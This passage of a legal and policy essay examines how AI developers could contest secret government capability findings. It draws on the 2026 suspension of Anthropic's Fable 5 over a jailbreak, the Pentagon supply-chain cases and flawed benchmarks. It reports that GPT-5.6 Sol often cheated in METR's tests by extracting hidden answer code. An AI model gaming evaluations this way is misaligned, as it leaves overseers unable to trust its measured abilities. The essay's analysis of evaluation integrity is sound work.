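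The order has few direct consequences for a covered model. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order, but it can decline to take part.

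Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported that only participating companies would see the details. A small developer outside that group would not know whether there is a procedure for challenging a designation, or what it is.

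Officials could publish the procedure, including who decides, how a developer asks for a retest and how long the answer takes, without revealing any test questions. The White House could argue that publishing the tests themselves would help developers train for them and might reveal which software weaknesses the NSA knows about, but neither reason applies to the procedure.

The scheme is also less voluntary in practice than on paper. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). He could cite what had happened to Anthropic in June as an example.

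### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending software against attack. Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

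On Thursday 11 June the government learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Amazon had already told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another matter and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

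The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that weekend that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials may well have asked for hours without explaining much, so the two accounts do not entirely contradict each other. If Sacks is right, though, Anthropic turned down a chance to avoid the order.

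The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter that evening. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

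Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a rule about military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain which of these uses the models made possible. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

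Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same night. It said the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. and lacked specific details of the concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said it had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and argued that other companies' models could do the same things.

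Kessler gave the government's account under questioning at the July hearing. He would not confirm the report about Jassy's call, and said the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

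Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no developer can provide.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that the company had made significant progress and suitable safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026),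 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and deal with security risks.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's side of the settlement. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. The company said that the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see why the old ones justified an emergency order, although a strong safeguard can still have a dangerous gap.

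### Did Anthropic receive a gist?

Anthropic negotiated an end to the order, so the gist test from the European court cases is only a point of comparison here. It is still useful because its criterion is whether the accused party knew enough to answer effectively. The table shows what Anthropic knew on the night of 12 June, according to the company and press reports.

| Information | Who supplied it | What Anthropic could do with it |
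|---|---|---|
| The models were a "national security threat" | Officials, by phone | Deny it |
| Foreign nationals could not use the models without a licence | Lutnick, by letter | Obey, and apply for a licence |
| Somebody had found a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards | Officials, orally | Argue that every model has such gaps |
| What the Amazon researchers did and what the model produced | Presumably Amazon | Repeat the work on other models |
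| The government's own evaluation of the risk | Nobody, as far as Anthropic disclosed | Nothing |

The letter alone would have failed the European Court of Human Rights' 2009 test, because it contained only a general assertion. The oral explanation might have given Anthropic just enough information to meet the test, if the jailbreak was the whole case against it.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about fifty organisations to a list of Mythos users the officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

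Lutnick's letter covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. He first restored Mythos 5 to organisations he had approved. Kessler's phrase about "dissemination" could reflect concern about foreign users or about the jailbreak. If foreign access was the real reason, Anthropic could have won the argument about the jailbreak without answering the case against it.

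Anthropic answered the jailbreak allegation in detail because it had Amazon's report. It tested at least eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that every one could reproduce the report's single working attack. With only the government's oral description, Anthropic could have said that the finding sounded minor, but it could not have tested the attack on other models. It also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic chose her, so her opinion is not neutral, but she could not have formed it without reading the report.

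In the detention cases, a date and a place could be enough for an alibi, but a developer accused of a dangerous test result often has to rerun the test, and for that it needs the prompts and settings. A gist that would satisfy a court in a deportation case may therefore give too little detail in a case about an AI model.

Even the full report did not settle the argument. Officials and Anthropic seem to have agreed that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but officials maintained that this unlocked dangerous abilities, while Anthropic said the finding involved routine defensive work. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

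Nobody had published a standard for deciding between them, and Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Rival developers would have to guess what that bar was, though the official said any model at or above it would have to go through the administration.

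On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidentiary threshold he had applied and whether other models had faced the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the developer had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix it. They suggested that he answer in a classified meeting if necessary.

The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Officials believed that a dangerous ability was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a court might well excuse them for acting first and giving reasons later. The comparison with a surprise asset freeze helps the government less than it seems to, though, because Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak and could not have made the danger worse by hearing the reasons. The government was also slow to give an official explanation once the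 models were offline, and the order had ended by the time Kessler testified.

Anthropic could also have argued, without needing any secret evidence, that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the numbers that make up the model. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could answer that foreign laboratories can use a model's replies to train their own, so access gives away much of the technology. Legion Legaltech, another company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it. As with Bank Mellat in Britain, a company that cannot see the evidence may do best by challenging the government's legal powers.

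### The supply chain designation and the California court

Anthropic's court cases began with a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for those uses. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March. It sued in California over a designation under one law and in the D.C. Circuit over one under another.

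These cases depended partly on a claim about what an AI developer can do to its own model, and officials had made that claim without consulting the developer. The cases did not concern a capability threshold.

The government's reasons in the California case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it disapproved of how the military was using it. Anthropic saw the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued. Its chief science officer and its head of public sector work then explained that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch it off. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using.

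The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including that the government had punished it for criticising official policy. On due process, she found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have cleared up if it had received notice. She found no urgency that could excuse the lack of notice. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

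The government also pointed out that the statute sometimes lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Judge Lin answered that the government had shown no sign that sensitive information had kept it from notifying Anthropic. The government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

The government could have corrected this mistake without revealing a secret. Had Michael's memorandum been classified, a judge reading it alone would have seen a senior official state that a company could sabotage a weapons system remotely. That sounds plausible to anyone who has had a phone app stop working after an update. A careful judge might have noticed that Michael cited no technical evidence, and so might a special advocate, as M's advocate did in London, but neither would necessarily have known that the claim was wrong.

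Anthropic could have answered the claim if it had been told one sentence: "We believe you can switch off Claude after we have installed it." The claim was a mistake about how the technology works in general, so a gist would have served as well as the document. The jailbreak dispute was about particular results, so the document mattered. A court deciding how much to disclose in an AI case could start by asking whether the dispute is about how the technology works in general or about particular results.

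### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic fared worse in its other case, before the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). On 25 September the judges upheld it by two votes to one.

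MeriTalk reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let it contest the decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges excused the lack of earlier notice because of urgency, noting that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic failed to persuade them that the Pentagon's continued use of Claude undermined the claim of urgency. The firm plainly thinks the decision was wrong, so its summary calls for some caution.

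Only five weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied the advance-notice rule to Hesai. The two decisions can be consistent, because the rule has always had an exception for urgency, which the judges used in the later case. But if a war that began around the same time is enough to justify the exception, a government could often claim it, and could easily do so for a model that officials think could attack a power grid.

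In Washington, the government had also given up its claim about interference with installed models, but the majority found enough other support for the government's position. Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply changed versions, and Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail to engage.

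Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's version of Claude. She had also discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them. Both judges may be right about the technology. Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon has installed, but it could train the next one to refuse certain orders. Whether that is a security risk depends on how much one trusts the company and the Pentagon's tests, and the majority thought the Defense Secretary was entitled to make that judgement.

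Rehman lost in Britain for much the same reason, because the question was about future risk. If a regulator may also rely on its distrust of a developer, seeing the evidence helps the developer much less than having a judge who insists that the decision rest on that evidence.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Her objection concerns the statute's scope, so it would hold even if the Pentagon had disclosed everything to Anthropic from the start.

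In both cases Anthropic eventually learned the government's stated reasons, so neither court had to decide whether a company could lose because of an accusation it had never heard. The courts may face that question if officials ever use the secret threshold in Executive Order 14409 to stop a model.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve the odds. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contracts, but Judge Lin's ruling against the wider bans remains in place.

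## How a developer could contest a secret AI capability finding, with a worked example

Anthropic could correct the Pentagon's claim about switching off Claude because the mistake concerned Anthropic's own product. A mistake in a secret test is harder for a developer to correct, because it may be in a question or in the marking, which only the tester has seen.

### Mistakes that only show in the test itself

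Tests of AI models often contain mistakes, even after experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct work. One required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

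OpenAI also found that models looked better than they were because they had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. Every leading model it examined could reproduce details of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A developer accused based on such a score could fairly argue that its model had memorized the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, which is the fault an accused developer would most want to find. An automated review identified this as the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks and human engineers in 9.4%, so even reviewers with full access to the test disagreed about which passes were real. Artificial Analysis, a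 company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

FrontierMath is closer to a secret test, because the research organisation Epoch AI keeps nearly all of its mathematics problems private. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A developer that knew only its model's score could not have found any of these errors. Finding them might not have helped its case either, since Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that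 the corrections raised scores across the board.

A result can also depend on one decision about scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded those attempts, the result was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

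METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. If a regulator had set a threshold of 40 hours, the model would have crossed it under two of the three counting methods. A company told only that its model had crossed the threshold would not know that the result depended on the choice of method. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester may partly cause the behaviour it then has to score.

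OpenAI, Epoch and METR looked for these problems and published what they found. A regulator with a classified test has fewer people who can look for them, and more reason not to disclose any they find.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a regulator tests a company's new model on 40 secret tasks. In each task, the model has to break into a copy of a computer that controls the pumps at a waterworks, and a program called a grader decides whether it succeeded. The threshold is 25%, or ten tasks. The model succeeds in 12, or 30%, and the regulator orders the company to withdraw the model.

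Nobody at the regulator has noticed that four of those successes came from faulty graders. Each grader checks whether a certain file exists on the target computer, but the task's setup program has already put the file there, so a model that did nothing would pass. Without these four tasks, the model has solved 8 of 36, or 22%, which is below the threshold. If only two of the graders were faulty, it would have solved 10 of 38, or 26%, which is still over the threshold.

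Forty tasks would be a small sample even if every grader worked. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are consistent with a result. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + z²/*n*), where z = 1.96

For 12 successes in 40 tasks, this gives 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%. The 25% threshold is well inside that range. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve ten or more of the 40 tasks a little over a quarter of the time. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, which is probably not true of a test that a few people wrote by hand.

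### If the company hears only the conclusion

Suppose the regulator's letter says only that the model has crossed the threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers could receive a notice like this under the US order of June 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define the phrase or set deadlines for the government's answers.

The company can deny the finding and question the regulator's legal powers. It can also run its own tests on the model, but hacking covers many skills. It might spend a month showing that the model is bad at stealing passwords from phones, when the regulator was worried about attacks on waterworks. Even if it guessed the right skill and the model scored 15%, the regulator could reply that its own testers had tried harder. The company may also drop a case it could have won, because it does not know how close the result was.

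### If the company receives a gist

A useful gist of a capability finding would contain at least seven things. The middle column shows what they might be in the invented case.

| Item | What the company reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale since March, without its safety filters | Check that the regulator tested the right model, and argue about the filters |
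| Ability tested | Breaking into control systems at utilities | Test the same ability |
| Number of tasks | 40, with one attempt at each | Calculate the margin of error |
| Scoring rule | A program checks whether a certain file is on the target computer | Ask whether anyone has tried the program on a model that did nothing |
| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools and eight hours of computing time per task | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
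| Score | 12 tasks | See how close the result was |
| Threshold | 10 tasks | Argue about whether the margin of error matters |

The company's best argument is now the margin of error. If the law defines the threshold as a score on this test, that argument fails, because 30% is over 25%. If the law refers to the model's real ability, the regulator can reply that the true rate might be 45%, and that a mistake in the company's favour could leave a city without water. Much would depend on the standard of proof. Under a rule like Canada's "reasonable grounds to believe", 12 successes in 40 might well be enough. The case would be closer if the regulator had to prove that the true rate was probably over 25%.

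The scoring rule could be the most valuable item in the gist. An experienced engineer who reads that a program looks for a file will wonder how the file got there. The company cannot check, but it can ask the regulator or the judge, and a single run would answer the question. If the company had been told only that "a program decides whether the attack succeeded", nobody would have thought to ask, so the amount of detail in the gist matters as much as its list of headings.

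Regulators have reasons to resist giving this much detail. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain why evaluators may want to hide their methods and scoring as well as their questions. A developer that knows how a test measures ability can build a model to suit the measurement. That risk is real, but Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows that an evaluator can publish a lot without giving away most of its questions. Epoch has released only twelve of the 338 problems, but anyone can read the model's instructions and see which software it may use, how much text it may process and how it earns a point.

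De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export control rules have given unclassified limits for decades, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The most sensitive item in the invented gist is probably the ability tested, because naming one make of pump controller would show attackers that it is weak. The phrase "control systems at utilities" avoids this and is still specific enough for the company to test.

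### If a special advocate and an expert see the test

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use special advocates in disputes about AI capability. De Mooy comes fairly close, arguing that a developer should get a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow national security redactions, and be able to appeal to another government authority. But she does not suggest that anyone should argue the developer's side on the redacted part.

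In the invented case, a special advocate working alone would probably miss the fault. M's advocate in Britain won by comparing the government's statements with its documents, but here the two match, since the graders recorded 12 successes and the regulator reported 12. A technical expert with a security clearance could find the fault within hours by running all 40 graders against a model that does nothing, because four would still record a success. British advocates have rarely had help from such an expert.

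The expert's discovery may not end the dispute, because the regulator will want to check whether the graders rejected correct answers on any of the other 28 tasks. OpenAI's engineers found many tests that made this mistake. If even one grader made it here, the model would be back at the threshold.

| How the tasks are counted | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the regulator reported | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
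| Without the four faulty tasks | 8 of 36 | 22% | 12% to 38% |
| Without the four, and with one wrongly rejected answer restored | 9 of 36 | 25% | 14% to 41% |

All three intervals include the threshold, so finding the fault removes the regulator's proof but doesn't prove that the model is safe. A sensible judge might order a new test before letting the model back on the market. The company is still much better off, since the regulator now has to justify keeping the order in force.

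The expert could also check whether the model remembers the answers. OpenAI gave its models a hint about a problem and asked them to reproduce the rest, and an expert could do the same without contacting the company. But only the company can search its training data. Suppose the expert suspects that three tasks are copies of an online hacking exercise. The advocate could ask the judge for permission to send the company a list of 500 exercises that includes the suspected one, and ask which ones the model trained on. The Canadian Committee's lawyers used the same method, and it might work better here because a company can search its records by computer.

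### Which remedy suits which secret

Besides a special advocate, a developer might ask for clearance for some of its own staff, a new test, or an outside reviewer who reads the whole report. How well each works depends on why the evidence is secret.

| Reason for secrecy | Cleared staff of the developer | Special advocate with an expert | Fresh test on the developer's model | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
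| Dangerous technical content | Best, since they know the model | Good, but slower | Good | Good |
| Secret test questions | Risky, since the questions may reach the people who train models | Good | Good if the questions are new | Good |
| Intelligence source | Worst, since they may recognise the source | Best | Helps only with what the model can do now | Can check the source, but does not argue for the developer |

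If the secret is dangerous technical content, the developer's own engineers should usually see it, since they can already get most of it from the model. They would also notice things an outsider would miss, such as a setting the company never uses. The regulator would still have to vet them, because the test records may describe weaknesses in real waterworks. The developer of a small model may have nobody with a clearance, in which case an outside reviewer would be quicker.

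Test questions are different, because an engineer who has read them cannot forget them. The company could promise to keep that engineer away from training for a year or two, but the regulator would have no easy way to check. A fresh test could avoid this problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, many of whom work at Google, describe a method that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. It works roughly as follows:

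1. One side rents a computer with a secure enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. Both sides check it before they send anything.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each side approves the other's program. Either can black out parts of its program, as long as those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
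4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

In the first live use, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had seen. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model.

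This trial was cooperative and required AVERI to place some trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Google found it too difficult to run the model without some of its own private software. Google's services also signed and checked the fingerprint. A regulator would be unwise to place the same trust in a company it was accusing. The company would have a strong reason to submit a weaker version of its model, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues raise even for ordinary evaluations, so the regulator would need to have kept a fingerprint of the model it first tested.

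Secrecy in both directions also does not correct marking errors. If the regulator in the invented case ran the same 40 tasks in an enclave, the four faulty graders would pass the model again, and the company still would not know why. A fresh test helps only if another team writes new tasks, and preferably more of them. With 200 tasks and a score of 22%, the interval would narrow to about 17% to 28%, which still includes the threshold. Good hacking tasks take a long time to write, so the regulator may never be certain in a close case. The law should therefore specify in advance what happens when the result is unclear.

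When the evidence comes from an intelligence informant, the developer needs a special advocate, because a cleared employee may work with the informant. A fresh test of the version on sale cannot rebut a tip that the company hid a stronger version of its model. The advocate can ask what the informant could have known, and the expert can say whether the claim makes technical sense. If the tip only prompted a test, the regulator can drop the tip and rely on the test, which it can disclose more safely.

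An outside reviewer could be the best choice when the only question is whether the test was sound. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors who read a company's private information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Those auditors would examine developers' safety claims, but a reviewer could check a regulator's finding in the same way. Because the reviewer has no client, he would look for wrongly rejected answers as carefully as for wrongly accepted ones, but he would not press the company's argument about the margin of error or ask the judge for a fuller gist.

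Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, offer the most detailed plan for contested findings. Under their plan, licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would evaluate AI systems, and the company would get the full report and a set period to answer it. If the company disputed a technical finding, a "skilled IVO panel" of evaluators who did not work on the original evaluation would review it. The record would show any remaining disagreement. They borrowed the idea from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator that can order an independent expert review of a firm.

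The plan assumes that the company may read everything about its own model, so it does not cover evidence that the state withholds for security reasons. The panel could still help with such evidence, because its members could have clearance even if the company's staff did not. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should be able to report that there is not enough evidence to decide, a rule in the plan that would particularly help an accused developer. That would be the correct finding in the invented case, but a regulator that could only choose between "crossed" and "not crossed" could not record it.

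### Delay

The most practical objection is that this process takes too long. Some Canadian certificate cases lasted many years, while the government lifted the order against Fable 5 after 18 days of pressure and talks. A company that is losing customers will usually prefer to negotiate a quick deal rather than go through a long hearing.

Clear rules would spare an AI dispute the constitutional challenges that slowed the Canadian cases, and the technical work can be fairly fast. Epoch announced the first results of its review on 11 May and released the corrected set of hundreds of problems on 12 June. One expert could check 40 graders in a few days. Getting a security clearance and negotiating access will probably take longer. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, were the main bottleneck in double-blind tests. Governments could reduce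 these delays by clearing a group of experts and agreeing standard terms before any dispute arises.

De Mooy would set a maximum period for the government's review of a new model and let the developer release the model if the time ran out, unless the government invoked a defined legal power and gave its reasons. Officials then couldn't block a release just by delaying. The same rule would be dangerous for an order that has already stopped a model, because a slow judge could put a real hacking tool back on sale. It might be better for such orders to lapse if the regulator fails to give the company a gist, and the expert the full test, within a week, because the regulator controls how quickly it does this.

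A regulator that has to act before the expert has reported could often limit the damage by restricting the model to approved users until then, as the US government did with Mythos 5. The prospect of an outside check within days might also lead officials to test their graders on a model that does nothing before they send the letter.

### Capture and the small pool of experts

Too few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small group of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and their contractors. They also cite a warning that evaluators and developers share social circles and ideas about risk. An expert in the invented case might have worked for the company, or for a rival that would gain from the order. Britain already has too few people willing to serve as special advocates.

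An expert who depends on the government for clearance and paid work may also hesitate to embarrass it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same problem on the developer's side, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator with the same right over an outside reviewer could suppress the finding that four graders were faulty. The reviewer should therefore be free to publish at least whether the test supports the result, after a check only for secrets.

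Kalkar and colleagues would pay the review panel from a reserve in a common fund and let the fund's administrator choose its members, so that neither side picks or pays its own judge. They also want evaluators to prove their skill in independent tests, as forensic laboratories do. A simple test for this work could give each candidate 40 tasks, a few of them with broken graders, and record who finds the broken ones. People from universities and software security firms could pass without having worked for an AI company, which would widen the pool.
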